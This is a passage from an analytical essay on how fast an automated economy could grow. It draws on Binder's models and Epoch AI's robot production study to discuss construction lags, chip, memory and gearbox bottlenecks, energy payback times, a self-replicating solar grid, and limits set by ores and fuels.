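*The AI industrial explosion* uses separate lags for structures and equipment. If equipment takes about five weeks to enter service and structures take half a year, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66. It falls to 0.59 if structures take a year and to 0.48 if they take two. Most factories now take one to two years to build, and the quickest large ones take about six months. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months.

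Construction adds less than its full duration to the average lag between investment and output, because builders commit resources gradually. The first concrete poured on a six-month project sits idle for six months, but the last machine installed sits idle for only days, so the average is about three months. Commissioning, the testing and adjusting of a finished plant, adds its full duration because all the capital is already in place. A plant that takes six months to build and another six to commission therefore has an average lag of about nine months.

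Delays slow the transition more than they slow steady growth. The table shows how many years energy output takes to double when all plants run round the clock and every kind of capital has the same lag.

| Largest share of output reinvested | No lag | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A lag of one year postpones the first doubling by about three years, probably because the work comes in rounds that must each wait for the one before. Industry must first build plants that make machinery and metals, then use them to equip more plants, and finally add enough power stations to double energy output. Binder's best guess is an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, which gives a first doubling in about four years. With a six-month lag and half of output reinvested, the second doubling takes another 2.3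 years.

These results assume that no factories are under construction at the start, which is pessimistic. Some new plants would be close to opening when full automation became possible, and companies that saw it coming would have begun building more. The model also assumes, optimistically, that robots build quickly and run everything well from the first day. Binder accepts both points but has modelled neither, because that would require guesses about how AI spreads that are at least as uncertain as the lags.

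### Minimums that AI cannot shorten

In a later version, Binder gives each industry its own lags and assumes that AI cuts them to the shortest times anyone has demonstrated. Some processes set a minimum time, such as hardening concrete, curing the heat-resistant linings of furnaces and conditioning catalysts. Nineteen industries, including metals, chemicals and chip-making, also need time to bring a finished plant into full operation, and Binder assumes that AI could cut this time to about a third.

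That assumption is doubtful for chips. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States describes the delays. A leading-edge plant takes two to four years to build, and concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. Equipment then has to run for weeks or months to expose faults that appear only with time. Finally, engineers spend one or two years raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Chips pass through thousands of steps, and a change in step 50 can cause a defect in step 350. AI could analyse each failure much faster, but testing a correction still means running more silicon wafers through the plant, and a single run can take months.

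The engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable robots, would raise annual growth in leading-edge chip capacity over the next two or three years from 14% to 17–18%. The doubling time for capacity would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four. The engineer says this is ultimately a guess.

Long delays alone would not make chip-making grow this slowly. With a = 0.8 and a lag of three years, the lag equation gives a doubling time of 2.2 years. The slower estimate also depends on limits at a few specialised suppliers, above all ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip features. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for a machine, and ASML's own suppliers would have to expand before it could make many more. The estimate covers less time than it takes to build a new plant and raise its yield, so it is informative about the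 first years of a transition but not about how fast chip-making would grow once ASML's suppliers had built new factories.

In steady growth, industry can cope with a sector that is slow to build by ordering ahead. If the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and chip plants take three years to build, the capital committed to chip plants has to be six times what is already in service. As Binder argued, the economy can afford this because chip-making is a small industry. But at the start of a transition, newly ordered plants are still three years from opening, so chip supply in the first years depends on what companies had begun building before they knew that full automation was coming.

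Existing chips might be enough for those years. If each robot needs a quadrillion operations a second, the central estimate for a human brain, 20 million robots would need about twice the capacity of the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026. That capacity was doubling every ten months, though the robots would have to share it with every other use of AI. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, supplying 20 million would take more than six years at the same pace. One reader commenting on *AI industrial takeoff* thought chips might not become the bottleneck until around the fourth doubling. The timing depends largely on how efficient the AI is.

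### Queues and permits

Binder's industry-by-industry lags leave out order backlogs. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years for one because others have ordered first. Binder counts only the three months, which is reasonable for steady growth because transformer factories would multiply along with everything else and the queue would not lengthen.

During the transition, a queue for a product is evidence that the industry making it is too small. The 71-industry model already accounts for some of this shortage by limiting each industry's output to its capacity, so adding the whole backlog as a further delay would count the same shortage twice. But the model groups transformers with household appliances, which treats dishwasher factories as if they could make transformers. A backlog of several years suggests that transformer capacity is much scarcer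 than the average for that group. Investors could pay to get their transformers sooner, but that would not produce more of them. Because energy is the last thing to double, shortages of electrical equipment could delay the milestone the model uses.

Binder also removes all the time companies spend getting permission to build. AI could write an application in minutes, but it could not shorten a public consultation whose length is fixed by law, or make a court hear an appeal sooner. Governments would have to make those changes. Binder agrees that regulation would slow deployment.

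Waiting for a permit ties up less capital than waiting for a building to go up. The company has usually bought land and paid for plans, but has not yet committed the steel and machines. It could also apply years in advance. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year with a two-year permit process, companies would have to apply for over three times as many plants as they were starting, which is feasible if they can predict where they will want them. Permits could therefore have little effect on the steady growth rate. The first wave of new sites would still wait the full two years, and in that time industry could expand only by running existing plants harder and adding machines to existing buildings.

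## How fast production has actually been scaled up

Companies and governments have often had to expand production quickly, and their results can be used to check the growth rates and lags in these models. The most detailed study for robots is by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière, published by Epoch AI in April 2026. They ask how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as factories could make. They look at how fast production is growing now, how fast it grew after earlier surges in demand, and what new factories and parts would require. They assume that people run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

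### Robot production today

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. But Denain and Rivière point out that going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. They also note that most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because the machines can do little useful work. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable, since customers already use those robots for inspection and security.

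The humanoid trend has nevertheless continued. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Smart Analytics Global of 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, which is a doubling every 6.3 months. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 and found a similar growth rate. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. A twofold disagreement about the base shifts a long forecast by only one doubling, but it matters more when growth is measured by comparing different organisations' counts. Comparing the Chinese figure with Smart Analytics Global's 5,100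 for a year earlier, for example, would give a doubling time of four months.

The research firms also disagree about who is buying. Smart Analytics Global attributes over 70% of shipments to industrial and commercial uses, whereas Counterpoint expects industry and services to overtake entertainment and research only over the next five years. If Smart Analytics Global is right, one of Denain and Rivière's reasons for doubting the trend is getting weaker. But the firm also expects growth to slow. It forecasts about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which is a doubling every 16 months.

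### What a surge in demand does

None of these trends includes the sudden, nearly unlimited demand that capable robots would create. To study the effect of such demand, Epoch AI uses six cases in which a war forced manufacturers to expand. The first two columns of figures below show how many times larger production became each year before and after the shock, and the last two are calculated from them.

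| Case | Before | After | Ratio | Doubling time of yearly production after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
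| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that, in the most comparable cases, a shock multiplies yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying that range to robots gives doubling times of 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for the established types.

The range depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. It excludes the highest case, synthetic rubber, and the lowest, drones, although the study's summary names drones as one of its examples. Including all six cases would widen the range to 1.2–4.7. Production of wheeled robots, which now doubles every 3.5 years, would then double every 22 months at the low end and in under five months at the high end.

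A ratio may also be the wrong measure to extrapolate from these cases. American tank production was already growing 2.57-fold a year before the shock, so its ratio is modest even though it then grew almost as fast as anything in the table. Rubber has the highest ratio because its production had been flat and close to zero. Yet even with wartime urgency and a great deal of government money, the rubber industry took four years to build.

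Estimates of how fast drone production has grown depend heavily on whether they cover the world or one country. *Industrial scaling*, an account on a personal website, reports that worldwide production sped up only slightly, while Ukraine's output rose from a few thousand in 2022 to over 2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, with a target of 7 million for 2026. That is roughly 20-fold growth a year for two years, then a doubling, then a planned rise of three-quarters. The number of Ukrainian manufacturers rose from about ten to about 500 in three years, and many of them started as workshops. Extrapolating from the doubling time measured in 2023 would have badly overestimated production in 2026.

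The wartime figures also include growth that came from switching existing factories to new products. American carmakers converted their plants to make military vehicles, which increased tank production without adding much industrial capacity. Suppose a product uses 1% of a country's industrial capacity and the government raises that share to 40%. Output of the product grows 40-fold while industry as a whole stays the same size. If output doubles every eight months, this takes three and a half years, about as long as the United States was at war. The wartime record is too short to show how fast production could grow once the existing plants had been converted.

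### Buildings and floor space

A robot maker that wanted to expand quickly would first have to wait for factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars eight months after groundbreaking, and car assembly resembles humanoid assembly more than most manufacturing does. Epoch AI therefore expects a new factory in China to take 6–9 months if money is no constraint, compared with a more usual 10–12. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, but converting an existing car plant there takes 6–10 months. Ford took 8–10 months to convert its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles.

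These times include constructing the building and installing and testing the production line. The Chinese figures are close to the lags of six months to a year that Binder tried in the transition model, and the Western figures are well above them. The location of the first robot factories could therefore affect the early growth rate as much as their productivity does.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the floor space on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid factory in the United States. It covers about 6,500 square metres and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or a little under one robot per square metre a year. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, which they equate to some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

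RoboFab currently makes only 150–500 robots a year. Even at the top of that range, 10 million humanoids would need 13 times as much floor space as the lower estimate. That estimate is still reasonable, because car plants produce about one vehicle per square metre a year and a car is much bulkier than a humanoid. But it assumes that humanoid makers will learn to run their production lines as well as carmakers do.

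### The gearbox problem

A factory also needs parts, most of which are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and building a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are also abundant. High-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, are the scarcest part.

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's knee or shoulder has to move slowly and carry weight. A reducer is a set of gears that lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a ratio of 100 to 1, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute with 100 times the torque, minus losses to friction. The gears have to fit closely, because any looseness at the shoulder becomes a larger error at the hand.

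A humanoid contains 20–40 reducers. The fairly simple design that Epoch AI uses has six planetary reducers, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. The supply of smaller strain wave reducers, used in wrists and fingers, would allow a million. Torque sensors and joint encoders, which measure force and position, would limit production to 1.25 million, and servo motors would limit it to about 4.5 million.

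All these limits assume that humanoid makers get the world's entire supply of parts, which they won't, since other machines use the same parts. More dexterous hands would lower the limits further. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot could need three times as many reducers. But simple grippers would be enough for much warehouse work and light manufacturing, and better software has often made up for simple hardware.

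Existing plans would roughly quadruple reducer output by 2030, but Denain and Rivière think it could grow 10- to 30-fold by then if demand surged. Reducers have tolerances of micrometres, about a thousand times looser than computer chips, and making them requires no clean rooms. Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low profits, as they did in solar panels and batteries, and they work close to their customers.

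Growing tenfold between spring 2026 and the end of 2030 means doubling every 17 months, and growing 30-fold means doubling every 11 or 12 months. American factories expanded tank and aircraft production faster than that, so the estimate isn't extreme. But new reducer plants would need precision grinding machines, so the makers of those machines would have to expand too.

### How many robots by 2030

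Epoch AI combines the limits on factories and parts to estimate how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Achievable | Plausible | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

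Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity to make humanoids, leaving about two years of rapid growth. Historical growth rates alone would have allowed 10–30 million humanoids, but accounting for factories and gearboxes cuts the estimate to between a third and a half of that. Drone production responds faster because small workshops can assemble drones.

The study puts humanoid production at about 200,000 a year when the surge begins. To reach 5–10 million a year three years later, production would have to double every six to eight months, with people doing all the work. That is faster than the one-year doubling Davidson and Hadshar suggest for robot factories that run themselves. In their case, however, the suppliers have to grow too, while a humanoid industry of this size could still draw on a much larger economy.

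### When the growing industry becomes the biggest customer

A fast-growing industry can outgrow its suppliers, as AI did with memory chips in 2026. AI data centres use enormous amounts of DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND flash, which stores data. In October, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) put the rise in memory costs at about 350% in a year. Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, the largest fall for any quarter on record.

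IDC expects phone and PC shipments each to fall about 14% in 2026 and the average phone price to rise 29%, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). AI orders and multiyear contracts take up roughly half of memory makers' capacity. Cheap phones are affected most, because memory is a larger share of their cost. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

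Memory makers have had a strong financial incentive to expand. Micron, the largest in the United States, took in $54 billion in the quarter that ended in early September, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. Gross profit was 87% of that revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. Yet Micron expects memory shipments to grow only slightly more than 20% in each of the next two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. At that rate, shipments would take more than three years to double.

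A lack of clean-room space is the main obstacle. Most of Micron's planned increase in spending is for construction, largely to add clean-room space from late 2028. According to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026), customers currently get about half the DRAM they ask for, and Micron will not move equipment into its new Hiroshima factory until the second half of 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). Very high prices have therefore led companies to order factories sooner, but for two years or more those prices will mainly determine who gets the existing supply.

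Micron also reinvests far less than it would in an economy growing as fast as possible. It spent $27 billion on plant and equipment in its 2026 financial year, about a fifth of its sales, and now plans to spend nearly that much in six months. Some readers of Tom's Hardware suspected that memory makers like scarcity, or fear owning idle factories when the boom ends. An industry that reinvested everything would build more, but it would still have to wait for its clean rooms to be built.

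The formula for a scarce import shows how soon a shortage like this could limit AI's growth. Suppose AI uses half the world's memory and its needs double every year (g = 0.7), while supply grows at Micron's pace (s = 0.2). AI would then need the entire supply after ln 2 / (0.7 − 0.2), or about 1.4 years. More efficient use of memory would delay this. Until then, AI can keep growing quickly by outbidding phone makers for memory, much as wartime tank production grew by taking over car plants.

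### How much the human workers matter

These growth rates are probably a fair guide to the first few years of an industry without human workers. People staffed every factory in these cases, but labour did not determine how fast production grew. Epoch AI estimates that assembling 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, whom companies could train while building the plants. RoboFab's plan for 500 staff implies nearly 800,000 at the same scale, though Epoch AI expects economies of scale to reduce that number. Even 800,000 is small compared with the 13 million people who work in American manufacturing.

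At those staffing levels, each worker assembles between 12 and 250 robots a year. A robot that could do the same job would take between a day and a half and a month to assemble another. Replacing assembly workers with robots would therefore do little to speed up early growth, which is limited by the supply of buildings and gearboxes.

Labour would start to matter later. Five more doublings would take production to 320 million humanoids a year and the assembly workforce to between 1.3 million and 25 million, with many more people at the suppliers. By then, an industry that depended on human workers would be competing for them with other employers, while an automated one could build more robots to do the work. Denain and Rivière likewise expect robots building robots to shorten their timelines only after the first few waves of production.

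No case in the study covers that later stage. Wartime production fell sharply as soon as governments stopped ordering, before a shortage of people or materials would have stopped it. Its managers also had skilled workers available when a machine broke down or a new line failed to work. The cases are good evidence that yearly output of a complicated machine can double in six to thirteen months while the rest of the economy supplies it. They provide almost no evidence of how fast the suppliers could double their own output at the same time.

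## Energy and raw materials

Every supplier of a growing industry needs energy, and the energy industry also needs it to smelt steel for power stations and refine silicon for solar panels. The energy payback time of a power station or solar panel is how long it must run to deliver as much energy as it took to build. A panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if everything else were unlimited and instantly available, such panels could not multiply faster than a growth rate of g = 1/10 per day, which means doubling every 6.9 days. An economy that ran on them could not keep growing faster than that either.

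### Every industry has a payback time

Building a steel mill takes steel, and making machine tools takes machine tools. An industry's payback time, T, is how long it takes to produce as much of its own product as was used to build it, including what its suppliers used. The growth rate of the whole economy cannot exceed 1/T for any of its industries.

In the earlier two-industry example, adding one unit a year of energy capacity takes two units of machines. Making them requires 1.11 units of energy, including what the energy industry itself uses. The energy payback time is therefore 1.11 years, which limits growth to 0.90 a year. The machine industry can make the equivalent of its own machines in one year, which gives a limit of 1 a year. The actual maximum is only 0.47 a year because the machine industry has to equip both industries.

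Binder used the 2017 US tables to calculate payback times for plants that run around the clock and need no offices, canteens or other facilities for human workers.

| Industry | Payback time, current methods | Payback time, all-electric with today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
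| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Maximum growth rate of the whole economy* | *1.15 a year* | *0.48 a year* |

Energy has the longest payback time in both columns, but it limits growth much more in the second, the all-electric economy. With current methods, oil and gas would allow a growth rate of 9 a year, about eight times the economy's maximum of 1.15. Even if energy were free, that maximum would rise only to about 1.5. In the all-electric economy, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the economy's maximum of 0.48.

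Electricity's increase from 30 days to 1.6 years is partly due to what the measure counts. Steelworks and cement kilns currently burn fuel, so much of the energy used to build a power station never passes through the grid, whereas in an all-electric economy all of it would. However, the economy's maximum growth rate does fall, which lengthens its doubling time from seven months to 17.

### The one-year doubling depends on fossil fuels

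The estimate that an automated economy could double in about a year assumes that it keeps burning fossil fuels. *The AI industrial explosion* also uses projected costs to estimate growth rates for an economy that runs entirely on one other source of electricity.

| Energy source | Growth rate, 2023 costs | Growth rate, 2030 costs | Doubling time, 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | – | 0.9 years |
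| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

The 0.45 in the last row is close to the 0.48 in the earlier table, but the two rest on different assumptions. The 0.48 is for an economy that has got rid of everything that exists only for human workers. That change helps raise the growth rate with fossil fuels from 0.79 to 1.15, and it should speed up a solar economy too. Yet 0.48 is lower than the 0.61 for solar without storage, so the calculation behind the 0.48 apparently assumes that solar power needs much more capital. Switching from fossil fuels to solar power cuts the growth rate by 43% in the last row (from 0.79 to 0.45) and by 58% in the earlier table (from 1.15 to 0.48).

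Binder's rate of 0.59, which allows for construction delays and costlier resources, makes too little allowance for the switch away from fossil fuels. Binder accounts for both this switch and poorer ores by doubling the capital that mining, oil and gas need, which lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Switching to nuclear power would instead lower it to 0.50, and switching to solar with batteries would lower it to 0.45. The same construction delays would then reduce these rates to about 0.44 and 0.40, for doubling times of 19 and 21 months. In August 2026, Binder put the doubling time of an electrified economy, at today's costs, closer to two years than one.

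Even that may be optimistic for solar power. A reader objected that four hours of batteries is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive.

### The least energy a material can take

Binder then asked how much faster an energy system could multiply if engineers designed it for that purpose, assuming decades of technical progress but no new physics. The energy needed to build such a system depends on its mass and how much energy each kilogram takes to make.

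Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to produce a kilogram of material. Turning iron ore into iron, for example, means removing its oxygen, which takes at least a fixed amount of energy, known as the Gibbs free energy. For most materials the minimum is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram. Steel takes about 13 MJ per kilogram today against a minimum of 6.6, and aluminium 76 against 29. Some of the gap is an artefact, because such figures usually include the fuel burned to generate electricity instead of the electricity itself. The best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Getting closer usually takes more equipment, which also needs energy to build.

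Producing other materials takes far more energy than the minimum, for reasons that are hard to remove. Miners dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, which takes much more energy than the chemistry does. Better processes therefore offer limited savings, and a design that uses much less material can save far more.

### A solar grid designed for copying

Fossil fuel, nuclear and solar plants could all, in principle, generate as much energy as was used to build them within days or weeks. Binder chose solar because fossil fuels run out and warm the climate, and nuclear plants take a long time to build. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years outdoors. Binder's parts need to last only one year, since by then a fast-growing grid would be many times larger.

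The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over soil, that machines would unroll on the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a micrometre thick; the upper one captures visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Thin coatings keep out water and resist scratches. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make, about half of it for the plastic. At 25% efficiency in a sunny place, each square metre would deliver 40 watts averaged over day and night, so in 1.2 days it would generate as much energy as was used to make the film alone.

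Copper cables carry the current from each hectare of film to a converter at its centre, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. Making the cables and converters takes about half as much energy as making the film. Modern converters use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a grid that doubles this fast, so Binder uses ordinary silicon, which requires a heavier iron core.

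Bare aluminium wires on steel towers then carry the power at 500,000 volts, which is about the best compromise between metal and tower height. Doubling the voltage cuts the metal needed for a given loss to a quarter but requires taller towers. A line from a solar field without batteries would be overloaded at noon and idle at night. It would need π²/4, or about 2.5, times as much conductor as a line that delivers the same energy steadily, because losses rise with the square of the current.

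For storage, Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron oxide into iron as they charge and let the iron rust in air as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but they need about a tenth as much material per unit of energy stored. Each MJ of capacity takes 3.8 MJ to make, mostly for the first charge and the nickel parts. Binder's figures imply storage for about 12 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for several cloudy days.

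| Distance from panels to users | Payback time without storage | Payback time with storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

With storage and a 1,000 km transmission line, the film accounts for 1.8 of the 10.4 days, the batteries for 2.0, and the cables, converters and transmission line for the other 6.6. Moving factories next to the panels would therefore save more energy than improving the panels.

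### From a ten-day payback to a doubling in two weeks

A payback time of 10.4 days would let this grid double in 7.2 days if the factories that make it took no energy to build and worked instantly. But factories do take energy to build. In Binder's design, an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and the metal it produces in a year takes 62 million MJ to make. After 16 days, the energy used to make the metal equals the energy used to build the cell. This period is the cell's breakeven time, b.

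Over a life of several decades, the energy in the cell would hardly matter. In an industry growing at a rate g, however, the average piece of equipment has been running for only 1/g, so the cell adds a fraction g × b to the energy cost of its aluminium. Binder estimated b for all 36 processes that the grid requires. The payback time then becomes

T = T₀ + gS,

where T₀ is the 10.4 days without factories. S is the sum, over all the processes, of the days each contributes to T₀ multiplied by its breakeven time, and comes to 154 days². Since g can be at most 1/T,

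Sg² + T₀g = 1,

which gives g = 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days for the grid.

Delays raise this to 16 days. Most processing steps take hours, but refining copper takes a week. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Binder assumes that most of the factories take two to three weeks to build, and that those that run hottest take up to five because their linings crack if heated too quickly.

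These construction times are much shorter than the six months that today's quickest large factories take, and the 36 processes include making silicon power devices. If every factory took six months to build, the same formula would give a doubling time of about 33 days for the grid. If every factory took a year, it would give about 51 days. In a separate test, Binder assumed that factories need as much capital as they do today, rather than the least that could do the job, and got 32 days. Assuming both today's amount of capital and six months of construction gives roughly two months, which is still several times faster than any estimate for the whole economy based on current methods.

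Moving materials between plants adds further delay. Each material typically passes through two or three links between plants, so if transport and waiting take ten days per link, they add 20 to 30 days between the first use of energy and the first power. Binder found that even with 12 days per link, the grid's doubling time stays at a month or less for all four designs studied, with and without storage, at distances of 0 and 1,000 km.

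### What nobody has demonstrated

Solar cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a commercial scale. The thin film would also have to survive a year outdoors, and the battery's catalyst would have to last as long. Researchers have tested the catalyst for only hundreds of hours.

The design could probably tolerate both a shorter-lived film and a simpler catalyst. If the film lasted three months instead of a year, replacing it would use only about 2% of the grid's energy, because the film takes little energy to make. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

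The factory designs are harder to check because Binder had Anthropic's Claude produce them and estimate their construction times. For the same throughput, most of the designs need between a sixth as much energy as present-day plants and about the same amount. Delivery vehicles need only a nineteenth as much, partly because they would run day and night. These targets are plausible, but no one has built such plants.

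Even if the grid doubled every two weeks, the economy would not double that fast. If energy were free and other production methods stayed the same, the economy's maximum growth rate would be about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Looking at one industry alone can overstate how fast the economy could grow. Machine tools have a payback time of 29 days, which would allow the economy to double in 20 days, but their suppliers and customers have to grow too. Binder thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much but that vehicles, robots and chips could, because their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from first principles.

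### Poorer ores

Rapid growth would also use up the best ores. If ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so *The AI industrial explosion* assumes that the capital needed per tonne rises in inverse proportion to the grade. Copper ore averaged about 2% metal in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about that much again, or 800 million tonnes. The poorest ore in use would then contain 0.37% copper, and mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as they do now. In an economy ten times its present size, the grade would fall to 0.15%, and mines would need 3.3 times as much.

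Copper mining may become far harder once ore grades fall to somewhere near 0.1%. In 1976 Skinner argued that scarce metals occur either as grains of ore, which a mill can separate from the rock, or as single atoms locked inside common minerals, with little in between. Extracting those atoms requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring, where it takes up more space but weighs half as much.

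The table shows what happens to the growth rate of 0.79 if mines or wells need several times as much capital.

| Industry that needs more capital | Twice as much | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

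Binder expects multiples of two to three for copper and similar metals and about 1.5 for iron, which together lower the growth rate by only 0.02. Metal mining has so little effect because all mining makes up about 1% of output, by Binder's estimate. *The AI industrial explosion* does not recalculate these losses for the faster growth rates in its third part, where industry uses a different mix of materials.

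Some metals are harder to obtain than averages suggest. Dysprosium, which keeps powerful magnets working at high temperatures, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so getting enough of it could mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in unneeded metals. Designers can use magnets without it, but the cheap alternative, ferrite, is only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure.

One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, and pointed out that electronics depends on gold. Binder did not reply to this point. The result is consistent with Skinner's barrier, but industry would turn to common rock only after exhausting its ores, and the reader expected people to economise as prices rose. Binder's solar grid uses neither metal, and electronics makers could buy gold that has already been mined, much of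 which is in vaults and jewellery.

### Oil, gas and coal

Oil would run short much sooner than metals, because people burn most of it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover roughly another 1,500 billion. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that about a third of past consumption went into building today's capital, and that building as much again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel people would burn in the meantime. Its main text concludes that expanding the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the oil, but the figures in its appendix imply that expanding it about threefold would be enough.

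Running out of oil would not stop growth by itself. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times the size of today's, and coal could support a much larger one. A reader noted that companies already make liquid fuel from natural gas and coal. Binder replied that the limit on oil applies only to current methods, and that many substitutes exist.

Climate damage would limit growth before coal supplies did. An economy eight times as large, burning the same mix of fuels, would emit as much carbon dioxide in one year as today's economy does in eight. Binder calls burning coal on this scale catastrophic. Governments would have to choose whether to give up faster growth to prevent it, and the rivalry Binder expects to raise reinvestment would also discourage them from switching to slower sources of energy.

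### Scarce elements in the solar grid

Solar power avoids a shortage of fuel, but building enough of it could run short of metals. Dividing the known reserves of each element by the amount in Binder's design shows how large the solar grid could become before that element ran out. For comparison, the world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW).

| Element | Use in the grid | Grid size that uses all reserves | Multiple of present energy use |
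|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Perovskite layers | 60 TW | 3 |
| Iodine | Perovskite layers | 70 TW | 4 |
| Tin | Perovskite and contact layers | 480 TW | 27 |
| Nickel | Mostly batteries | 540 TW | 30 |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 TW | 62 |
| Iron | Towers and batteries | 3,200 TW | 180 |

Caesium and iodine would run out within two doublings. Seawater contains ample iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks perovskite layers without caesium should be possible. Tin and nickel would run out after nearly five doublings. Known copper reserves would last only until panels covered about a fifth of the land. Binder writes that copper would begin to run short only after panels covered most of the land, so he seems to be counting on undiscovered deposits.

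Reserves are what miners can extract profitably now, and they usually grow as prices rise. But the table doesn't include material for other uses or for replacing parts of the grid. If panels lasted a year, the grid would need its full amount of caesium and iodine again every year unless almost all of it were recycled.

### Land and heat

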